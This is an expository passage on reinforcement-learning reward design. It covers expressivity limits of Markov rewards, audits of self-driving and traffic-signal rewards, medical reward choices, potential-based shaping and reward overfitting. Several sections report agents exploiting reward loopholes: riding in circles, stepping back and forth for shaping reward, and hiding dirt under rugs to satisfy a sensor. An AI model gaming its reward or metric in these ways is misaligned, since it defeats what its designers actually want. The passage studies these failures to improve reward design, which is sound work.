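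The strong claim is false for ordinary Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an order among policies and an order among runs. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

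The delivery robot can face a smaller version of this problem. It passes through two corridors, and the staff want it to keep to the same side in both but do not mind which. Suppose keeping left earns *a* in the first corridor and *c* in the second, while keeping right earns *b* and *d*. The consistent policies then earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the inconsistent ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the two consistent policies cannot both beat the two inconsistent ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting does not help, since it only shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor. The manager could tell the robot to keep right, but then it could not use the left side in a building where that would be easier.

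To see how often this happens, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks are a poor guide to the tasks people care about, so engineers cannot use these results to estimate how often a real task will lack a suitable reward. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the procedure needs a complete model of the environment.

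Skalse and Abate's results are closer to practice. They proved that a single reward can reproduce a multi-objective rule only if the rule is a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes lexicographic rules, max-min rules and hard limits, except in trivial cases. They also considered the utility functions that economists use to describe risk aversion, in which each additional unit of return counts for less. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all conceivable runs the same way give returns that differ only in scale and by a constant. Changing the reward for each step therefore cannot turn the return into one of these utility functions.

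Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the matter from the other side and asked what preferences must be like for a reward to represent them. They began with the four axioms of expected utility theory, set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: any two options can be compared, even if the verdict is indifference.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
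- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms give every complete history a numerical value. They do not guarantee that the value splits into rewards for single steps. For that, Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which leads to the formula

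$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *u* is the value of a history, *t* is a step and *h* is what follows it. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures can shrink the difference between their values but cannot reverse it. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. It covers discounted, average-reward and episodic tasks.

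A failure can be traced to a specific axiom. The two-corridor example violates the fifth, because in the second corridor keeping left is better than keeping right if the agent kept left in the first, and worse if it kept right.

Hard limits violate the independence axiom, as an example from Bowling and colleagues shows. The goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of a second at zero or above. Option A scores 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second, so it is allowed. Option B scores 1 and −1, so it is not allowed, and A is preferable. If each is mixed half and half with option C, which scores 0 and 1, the mixture with A scores 0.25 and 0.5, and the mixture with B scores 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with B is preferable. Someone who finds hard limits reasonable can take this as a reason to doubt the axiom. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions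 under which the reward hypothesis holds, rather than declaring it true or false.

The varying discount factor in their theorem resembles an earlier one in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019). Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff for ever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes that include jumps. These values don't look irrational, but no reward with a fixed discount factor can produce them if the model has only three states, one for each path. With a factor of 0.9, for example, rewards that fit the high path and the routes with jumps imply values of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one.

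Pitis proposes a discount factor that depends on the state and the action and can temporarily exceed 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. He also proves that a model with a fixed discount factor can always match the value of the best policy, which weakens the case for replacing it. The fixed model can still misstate the values of other policies, and how much this matters depends on whether training finds the best one.

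### A richer state, another language, and their price

Including more of the past in the state removes many of these gaps. If the state records which side the robot chose in the first corridor, an ordinary reward can express the staff's wish for consistency by subtracting 1 when the robot switches sides.

The same remedy works for some risk-sensitive goals. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If variance in the total is penalized heavily enough, the best choice is always the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy can do this only if the state records the first reward. With that record in the state, an ordinary reward function can express the goal.

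*Reward machines* make such memory explicit. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes them as finite automata that summarise the history relevant to the reward. Each machine has internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule that assigns a reward to each move. The corridor task needs three internal states: no side chosen yet, left and right.

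Adding memory to the state makes learning harder, because each yes-or-no fact stored can double the number of states. Ten such facts can multiply it by 1,024. When rewards depend on the whole history, Abel and colleagues doubt that learning is feasible at all. Pitis's general construction adds enough history to the state to restore Markov preferences, but it may need infinitely many states even when the original task had only a few. The designer also has to know beforehand what the robot should remember.

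Designers can also state objectives in a formal language other than rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. Reward machines, average reward and linear temporal logic are among five that can each express a task the other four cannot. The most expressive formalisms can express every objective that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no current method can optimise such objectives in general.

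*Linear temporal logic* is a language for statements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the server room", which read much more like an expert's instructions than a table of numbers does. However, Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of practice only if some fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies the statement. No fixed number of steps is enough for "eventually reach the goal".

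Their argument uses two buttons. Each press of one leads to the goal with a small probability *p*, each press of the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which button is which. In *N* presses, its chance of seeing anything happen is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 0.001, that chance is less than 10% after a hundred presses, and for any number of presses a small enough *p* makes it negligible. An agent that chooses the wrong button never reaches the goal, which is the worst possible outcome. Discounting the reward limits the loss, because when *p* is tiny the goal is so far off that even the right button is worth almost nothing.

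This kind of convenience is a major reason Markov rewards remain standard. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that their history has more to do with how well they suit dynamic programming than with how much they can express. Dynamic programming calculates a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

An engineer can often still find an ordinary reward that works in a single environment. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, which is hard to express as a reward because rewards depend on what the agent does rather than what it could do. In any one building, the engineer can list every place from which a delivery robot could not return to its charger, such as the far side of a door that locks behind it, and penalise entry to each. The list is wrong for the next building because the doors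 are different. Skalse and Abate proved that, for instructions that truly depend on what is possible, no single ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment. Abel and colleagues found more generally that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that suits them all.

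## Missing, misweighted and badly measured outcomes

Many reward functions leave out an outcome, give it an unreasonable weight or measure the wrong thing. These mistakes don't come from limits on what a reward can express, and people can often find them by hand before training a policy. Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks to catch such mistakes and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The sample included every such paper they had found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from venues devoted to driving. They studied ten of the papers closely enough to reconstruct most of the task.

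A reward that fails any of the first four checks below has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

| Check | What to look for | A failure is | Driving papers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving, not for an outcome | a fault | 13 of 19 contained shaping |
| Preference order | A higher return for a run that people agree is worse | a fault | 7 of 9 |
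| Risk | Driving scores above staying parked despite far too many crashes | a fault | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A trained policy misbehaves in a way that the reward pays for | a fault | no count, one mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | a warning | no count |
| Outcomes counted twice | Two terms measure the same thing | a warning | no count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until one learner did well | a warning | 8 of 8 |
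| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | a warning | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because only eight teams described how they designed their reward, and because a collision seems impossible in one of the ten tasks.

### What the reward counts

A driving reward that measures progress but not effects on passengers has no penalty for violent braking. Official measures of self-driving cars have similar gaps. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automatic mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving, and this figure covers two of them, distance and one kind of bad event. The figure also gets worse when a cautious safety driver takes over early, even if that prevents a collision.

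Counting an outcome twice is harder to spot. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both count the same dented bumper, but neither can simply be deleted, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the car itself, then dropping the damage to the car, which the repair penalty already counts.

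A reward function can also include a term for an outcome but measure that outcome badly. The natural measure of a car's progress is the share of the route it has covered, but this gives a car that always stops halfway the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second car. The value of half a trip depends on the passenger's plans, such as whether they are going to buy urgent medicine or a snack, and the car seldom has that information.

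Bad weights are easy to miss until someone converts the units. One of the audited rewards subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian but adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h the car gains 100 in less than a fifth of a second. The same reward subtracts 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so one second there loses ten times as much as hitting a pedestrian. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers used, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for complete destruction of the car, as much as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. In both cases, the main deterrent is that a crash ends the run and the car loses the reward for the rest of the trip.

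Official figures can help set some weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure used to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost.

The most common content error in the audit was rewarding a style of driving. Thirteen of the 19 rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping to one lane or steering straight. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A fuel penalty can discourage useful manoeuvres too, but with the right weight it would hardly affect the number of collisions. Fuel is also a real cost, whereas lane-keeping has no value of its own to offset the harm.

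Such terms are shaping rewards, and they are unsafe because they can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely and found shaping rewards in eight. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the measure of success or discussed any guarantee that they were harmless.

### A crash that scores higher than a parked car

To check whether the rewards ranked outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Almost everyone would prefer the second run, but seven of the nine rewards gave the first a higher return.

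With the CARLA reward and a route of one kilometre, the crash has a return of about 501, the parked car gets 0, and a completed trip gets 1,003. The completed trip ranks first, so an optimal policy would drive correctly, but a policy that crashes on every trip still ranks above one that stays parked. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game and had no collision term, so it is unfair to judge it by the standards of real roads.

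Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would not fix the seven rewards, because the crash comes at the end of the drive, so discounting shrinks its penalty more than the rewards collected on the way.

### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward that ranks a parked car above a guaranteed crash may still permit far too many crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre, loses 100 per collision and earns 0 while parked. If it has one collision every *D* kilometres, it earns *D* − 100 over that distance, so driving scores higher than staying parked whenever collisions are rarer than one per 100 km.

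Human drivers do much better than that. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives US figures by age for 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate, at 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their sixties had the lowest, at one every 668,000 km.

More recent data cover drivers of all ages. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The National Safety Council (NSC) reports that 10.9 million drivers were in police-reported crashes that year, or one crash per driver every 484,000 km. Its own estimate of 23.3 million, which includes unreported crashes, reduces the distance to about 228,000 km.

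With a reward of 1 per kilometre, the collision penalty would have to be about 112,000 to hold the car to the standard of a 16-year-old driver. A penalty of 100 is more than a thousand times too small.

Knox and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the published rewards. They looked for the *indifference point*, the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

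$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If a route is *L* kilometres long and a crash happens halfway, the distance per collision at that point is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L$$

Only two of the nine rewards have an indifference point of this kind, because the other seven favour driving even if every trip ends in a crash. One of the two, from a paper on crossing road junctions, gives the car 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A 4-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit returns −1. The equation gives *p* = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. As the route is about 20 metres long, driving has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

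The paper also used a 60-second limit for junctions where the car's view was blocked. The penalty for waiting is then 3. With everything else the same, the distance per collision falls to less than 50 metres, so changing the termination rule more than doubled the number of crashes the reward allows.

The other reward was the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one collision per 1.02 km. (The crash return printed in the appendix does not fit this result, but recalculating from the stated assumptions gives 1.02.) Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the teenage rate by 37, which gives roughly one crash every 3,000 km. All nine rewards had indifference points at higher crash rates than that. Knox and colleagues put the difference between the drunk teenager's rate and the strictest reward's at a factor of 2,000, although the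 figures they cite give a factor closer to 3,000.

One practical argument for small penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so if the penalty is 112,000 per crash, the best policy it can find may be never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of the task should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest, but did not test, starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

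### Loopholes and working habits

Unlike checks made by reading the reward function before training, the loophole check starts from a trained policy's behaviour. In a well-known example of a loophole, an agent circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. To test a suspected loophole, a designer estimates the return of the bad run, alters the run just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and estimates the return again. If the return falls, the reward function encouraged the bad behaviour.

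Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who work by trial and error remove them before publication. They found a mild one in the racing game, where the reward fell as the car moved away from the centre of the track. The reward's designers admitted that their cars kept to the centre instead of taking the best line.

The last two checks in the table concern how the researchers worked, so failing them doesn't prove that the reward is faulty. But poor reporting makes faults harder to diagnose. Only three of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping reported the return their policies achieved, and without it readers can't tell a bad reward from a failure to learn.

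### Thirty rewards for one road junction

Traffic lights pose similar problems. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) compares 30 rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester, using the same algorithm and settings for each. At each decision, the agent gives a green light to north–south traffic, east–west traffic or all the pedestrian crossings. A separate controller enforces safety rules, such as minimum green times, so the reward does not need to cover them.

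Most earlier work on traffic lights ignored pedestrians, an omission that the check for missing outcomes would have caught. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, 2020), the previous comparison at this junction, covered only vehicles. An agent trained on a reward that counts only vehicles is never rewarded for stopping the cars to let people cross.

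Adding a term for pedestrians did not always help. These are the average waiting times in seconds in normal traffic for some of the rewards and for a conventional system:

| Reward | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.39 | 849.52 |
| Delay, 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 7.92 | 26.21 |
| Number of people and vehicles let through, equal weights | 18.71 | 23.60 |
| Number let through, 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 26.28 | 101.07 |
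| Queue length | 7.87 | 16.47 |
| Average speed | 7.61 | 16.31 |
| Conventional signals triggered by vehicles | 10.62 | 38.36 |

When vehicles and pedestrians were weighted equally, the delay reward produced the shortest vehicle wait of all 30 rewards, but pedestrians waited an average of 14 minutes. Each run lasted only 30 minutes, so a wait that long means the agent had almost stopped letting people cross. Moving most of the weight to pedestrians cut their wait to 26 seconds and added about a second and a half to each vehicle's wait.

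Nearly everyone would prefer the second policy, but the equal weights may not have been a mistake, because they probably gave the agent good reason to let people cross. About 857 vehicles arrive during a run, so switching to the second policy delays drivers by roughly 1,300 seconds in total and saves each pedestrian about 823. If everyone's waiting time counts equally, the second policy is better whenever at least two pedestrians arrive. This is not proof, because the delay reward also counts slow driving.

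The agent may have failed to learn this, as Jueng's agents did when the pit's reward was 5. Its discount factor of 0.8 gives a reward ten decisions away about a tenth of its full weight, and stopping the traffic lowers the reward immediately. The agent also had no direct record of how long anyone had been waiting. Its input covered only the last 12 seconds and showed whether someone had pressed the crossing button, but the penalty for a waiting pedestrian kept growing. If the agent did fail to learn this, the 95% weight made up for its short-sightedness and is weak evidence of how much the designers valued pedestrians.

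When the reward was based on the number let through, moving 95% of the weight to pedestrians made them wait four times as long, which also suggests that these weights are a poor guide to priorities. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton favour rewards based on speed or queues, which needed no such weights and describe the junction at a single moment instead of growing over time. They warn that weights tuned by hand for one junction cannot be carried over to another. Their comparison is limited because it used one type of algorithm and scored only the best of ten trained copies for each reward.

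The study's printed formula for the average-speed reward contains an error. It adds a term that rises with the time pedestrians spend waiting, up to a cap, so an agent would get more reward for keeping people at the kerb. The trained agents did not do this, which suggests that the sign is wrong in the paper and not in the software. Anyone who copied the printed formula would be training on a different reward from the one the study used. Some of the study's agents have since controlled real traffic at the junction.

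### What the checks can miss

The driving audit covers research papers published before 2021, most of them about simulated cars not intended for real roads, and excludes the rewards that car companies use internally. Some of its classifications are judgement calls. One reward encouraged cars to keep right when the lane was free, which counts as shaping in some US states but is a legal requirement in others. Where a paper gave no route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre, so the individual returns are rough. The finding that some rewards favour crashing depends less on that assumption, because in most of the seven cases crashing scored higher by hundreds of points.

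*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) returned to driving three years later and found no comprehensive method for validating a reward other than the eight checks. It argues that people cannot carry out all of the checks by hand, because driving involves too many situations for anyone to verify that a reward never encourages bad behaviour. The review calls for automatic validation and suggests starting with software that generates dangerous traffic situations.

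A reward can also be wrong even if it passes every comparison its designers think of. Osei's sensor reward correctly ranks a clean floor above a dirty one, and someone would notice the flaw only if they thought to compare a clean floor with a rug over the dirt. A strong optimiser can search through far more runs than the handful that designers compare.

The preference and risk checks also need people to agree on which result is better, and in medicine they often do not. For example, doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Some researchers have rewarded a learner for patients' survival, and others for improvements in an organ-failure score called SOFA. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes survival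 as simpler and harder to misspecify, but a single result at the end of treatment gives the learner little information to learn from. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SOFA, partly because it gives information throughout the treatment.

The choice of which outcome to reward can considerably change the treatment a policy recommends. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained policies on the hospital records of 7,956 patients. Their standard reward tracked hourly changes in a patient's predicted risk of death. When they replaced it with rewards based on survival time and the final SOFA score, the policies recommended high doses of fluid more often. In one version, the policy recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time.

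Besides changing the reward, Lu and colleagues stopped training much earlier for the longer-term rewards, and those policies varied more from one training run to the next. They could not say which policy was better, because the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, and trying the policies on real patients could be dangerous.

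## Rewards that help learning, and rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward can rank every policy correctly and be almost useless for training. Suppose the delivery robot stands at one end of a straight corridor, 59 steps from the desk. It can only roll forward or back, and it earns 1 on arrival and 0 for every other step. With any discounting, this reward correctly makes rolling straight to the desk the best policy. But until the robot first arrives, every action has earned 0, so the learning algorithm has no information about which actions are better. Moving at random, the robot takes about 3,500 steps on average to reach the desk for the first time.

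*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compares this reward with a penalty of 1 for every step before arrival, in a simulated corridor of the same length. The best policy is the same under both, but Q-learning found it faster with the penalty. Its table of estimated returns starts at zero, and the penalty makes every action the agent has tried look slightly worse than those it hasn't, which pushes the agent into unfamiliar places. The paper cites a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which found that in such tasks without chance events, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal-only reward, but with a penalty per step it grows at most with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

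Discounting also makes learning harder. With a discount factor of 0.95, the right action at the far end of the corridor is worth only 0.0024 more than the wrong one under the goal-only reward, compared with 0.0485 more under the step charge. A small error in the value estimates can hide the smaller difference.

Reward functions with the same best policy can differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and some lava. About 5,000 of them had the intended best policy, but Q-learning's progress varied widely among them.

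Engineers usually respond to a sparse reward by adding shaping rewards. These do not always help, even when they leave the best policy unchanged. When Sowerby and colleagues put equal subgoal rewards at every third square of a corridor, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned faster when the rewards increased toward the goal. These tests mainly used Q-learning in tiny worlds, and the method that produced the good rewards had to be given the right policy.

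### Paid for stepping back and forth

Careless guidance can also change the task. Put the robot one step from the desk, pay it 10 for a delivery, which ends the run, and add 1 for each step toward the desk, with no charge for moving away. Delivering now earns 11. The robot can instead step back, step forward, and go on like that for ever, which earns

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

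With a discount factor of 0.99 this comes to 49.7, so the best policy never delivers the parcel. With a factor of 0.9 it comes to 4.7, and delivering is best. The best policy changes at a factor of about 0.956.

The engineer's original reward of 0.2 per metre has the same flaw. If the robot covers a metre per step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns 10.2 by delivering and 9.95 by going back and forth, so the reward only narrowly favours delivering. With a discount factor of 0.995, going back and forth earns 19.95, which is more than delivering earns.

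Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### Guidance that leaves the ranking alone

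A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this risk. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which can be thought of as height on a hill. The guidance for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The robot gains reward for climbing and gives it back when it comes down. To see why this cannot change the best policy, add up the guidance over a run, discounting as usual. The first step contributes γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), which cancels the γΦ(*s*₁) from the first. Every later step cancels part of the one before it in the same way, and after *T* steps only the two ends remain:

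$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. If the run ends, the designer removes that term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy receives the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen points out, this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

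Now let Φ be minus the robot's distance from the desk in steps. One step away, Φ is −1. Delivering earns guidance of 0 − (−1) = 1, plus 10 for the parcel, for a total of 11, as before. Stepping back earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, and stepping forward again earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01. After discounting, the round trip earns 0.0199. If the robot repeats it for ever, the total is exactly 1, the same guidance it would have received for delivering. Going back and forth is therefore worth 1 and delivering is worth 11, and the difference of 10 is the reward for the parcel alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common statement that a loop earns no guidance at all. Single steps in a loop can earn positive guidance, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

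Guidance of this kind works like a first guess. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora showing that, in Q-learning with a table, adding the guidance has the same effect on the updates as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, and a good one approximates it. Klassen gives an example from the 1999 paper, a grid where each step costs 1 and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the negative of the distance divided by 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the return.

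Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can change which policy is best in some environment. An engineer who knows more about the environment may still find another change that is safe there.

### What the guarantee requires

The discount factor in the formula has to match the one used in training, or the terms do not cancel. The obvious fix for the robot is a penalty of 1 for each step away from the desk, which is the formula with γ = 1. If training uses 0.99, this fix is equivalent to the correct formula minus a hundredth of the robot's distance from the desk at every step. The extra penalty is harmless in a straight corridor, but in general it favours routes that stay close to the desk over quicker ones.

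Setting Φ to zero at the end of a run is easy to get wrong because the result can look absurd. The robot in the earlier example loses 1 per step, gains 10 for arriving after 40 steps and loses 20 for a crash, which ends the run. Without discounting, it scored −30 for arriving and −21 for crashing immediately. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and is set to zero when the run ends, the robot gets 40 points of guidance for crashing at the start, which an engineer reading the logs would probably take for a bug. But arriving also earns 40 points of guidance, spread over the trip, so the scores become 10 for arriving and 19 for crashing, and crashing is still ahead by 9.

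If the engineer deletes the 40 points for crashing, the crash scores −21 again and arriving scores higher. The deletion happens to repair a faulty reward, but it does so by changing the task. It adds a crash penalty that nobody chose, which is 40 at the start of the trip and only 5 when the robot is five steps from the desk.

The example also shows that potential-based guidance preserves a ranking exactly, even when the ranking is bad. Osei used it for the cleaning robot, with a potential based on the negative distance to the nearest dirt or to the bin. The robot still learned to lay rugs, because the sensor's reward already favoured doing so.

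The potential also has to stay fixed during training or change in a controlled way. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko that allows it to change if each step uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software then updates the potential of the state entered but not that of the state left, the terms no longer cancel.

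### Why designers often do without it

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 15 of whom had shaped their latest reward. They did not ask whether this shaping was potential-based, but none of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues closely examined discussed a guarantee for its shaping.

One reason may be that the theorem guarantees that a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. A poor potential can slow learning, and a good one requires an estimate of the returns that the agent is supposed to learn. Bahrpeyma finds only partial theoretical results on when guidance helps.

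Designers may also want an agent to prefer certain states in the long run, which a potential cannot achieve. A potential that is highest in the middle of the lane rewards a car for moving to the centre but takes that reward back when the car leaves, so it creates no long-run preference for the centre. A designer who wants the car to stay there has to make that preference part of the task itself and justify it, as with fuel or wear.

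Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, do not naturally have the potential form either. Researchers have proposed corrections that leave the best policy unchanged under other assumptions. According to Bahrpeyma, a correction published by Forbes and colleagues in 2025 kept the benefit of the bonus in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections had done no better than exploring without a bonus. This correction relies on the agent's estimates of future reward and assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

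Neural networks weaken the connection between theory and practice further. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential should make no difference, since it shifts all returns equally. Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that the constant measurably changes how well the guidance works with neural networks. The best policy is still the same in theory, but the constant may affect how close the learner gets to it.

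How well a reward guides learning can also depend on what the learner already does. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) treats leaving the best policy unchanged and giving useful feedback as separate aims, and presents a method that keeps adjusting the reward to the learner's current policy. In one experiment, learners that started with different policies received different rewards for the same task. A designer who adjusts a reward while watching one algorithm learn may also be fitting the reward to that algorithm without intending to.

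### Overfitting a reward

Booth and colleagues call the result *reward function overfitting*. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training examples at the expense of new ones. Similarly, a reward is overfitted to a learning context if some other reward does worse in that context but better across the wider range of contexts in which people might use it.

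In symbols, let *M* be the task metric, D₁ the context or contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and D the wider range. Write π(*r*, D) for a policy trained with reward *r* in a context from D. Then *r*₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is an *r*₂ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\pi(r_1,D_1))\bigr]>\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\pi(r_2,D_1))\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\pi(r_1,D))\bigr]<\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\pi(r_2,D))\bigr]$$

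The right policy may be optimal under both rewards. Overfitting is defined by what training produces, so a reward can pass every check in the driving audit and still be overfitted.

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water task that their 30 participants also used. Each run lasts 200 steps and is scored by the number of steps without hunger. Eating removes hunger for only one step, so the agent has to keep eating. At every step it also has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to return to the water.

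Each reward consists of four numbers, which apply when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. The metric itself therefore corresponds to 0, 0, 1, 1. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that obviously rewarded the agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards.

They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 runs and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate over the whole of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They used discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. (The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates.)

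Training neural networks takes longer, so they compared algorithms on only 107 rewards. The participants had written these rewards by hand, and the best policy under each was the right one, at least when the food and water were close together. Besides Q-learning, they tested DDQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly.

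They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The last column below converts τ into the approximate share of pairs on which the two rankings agree. Chance agreement would be 50%.

| Change | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
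| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

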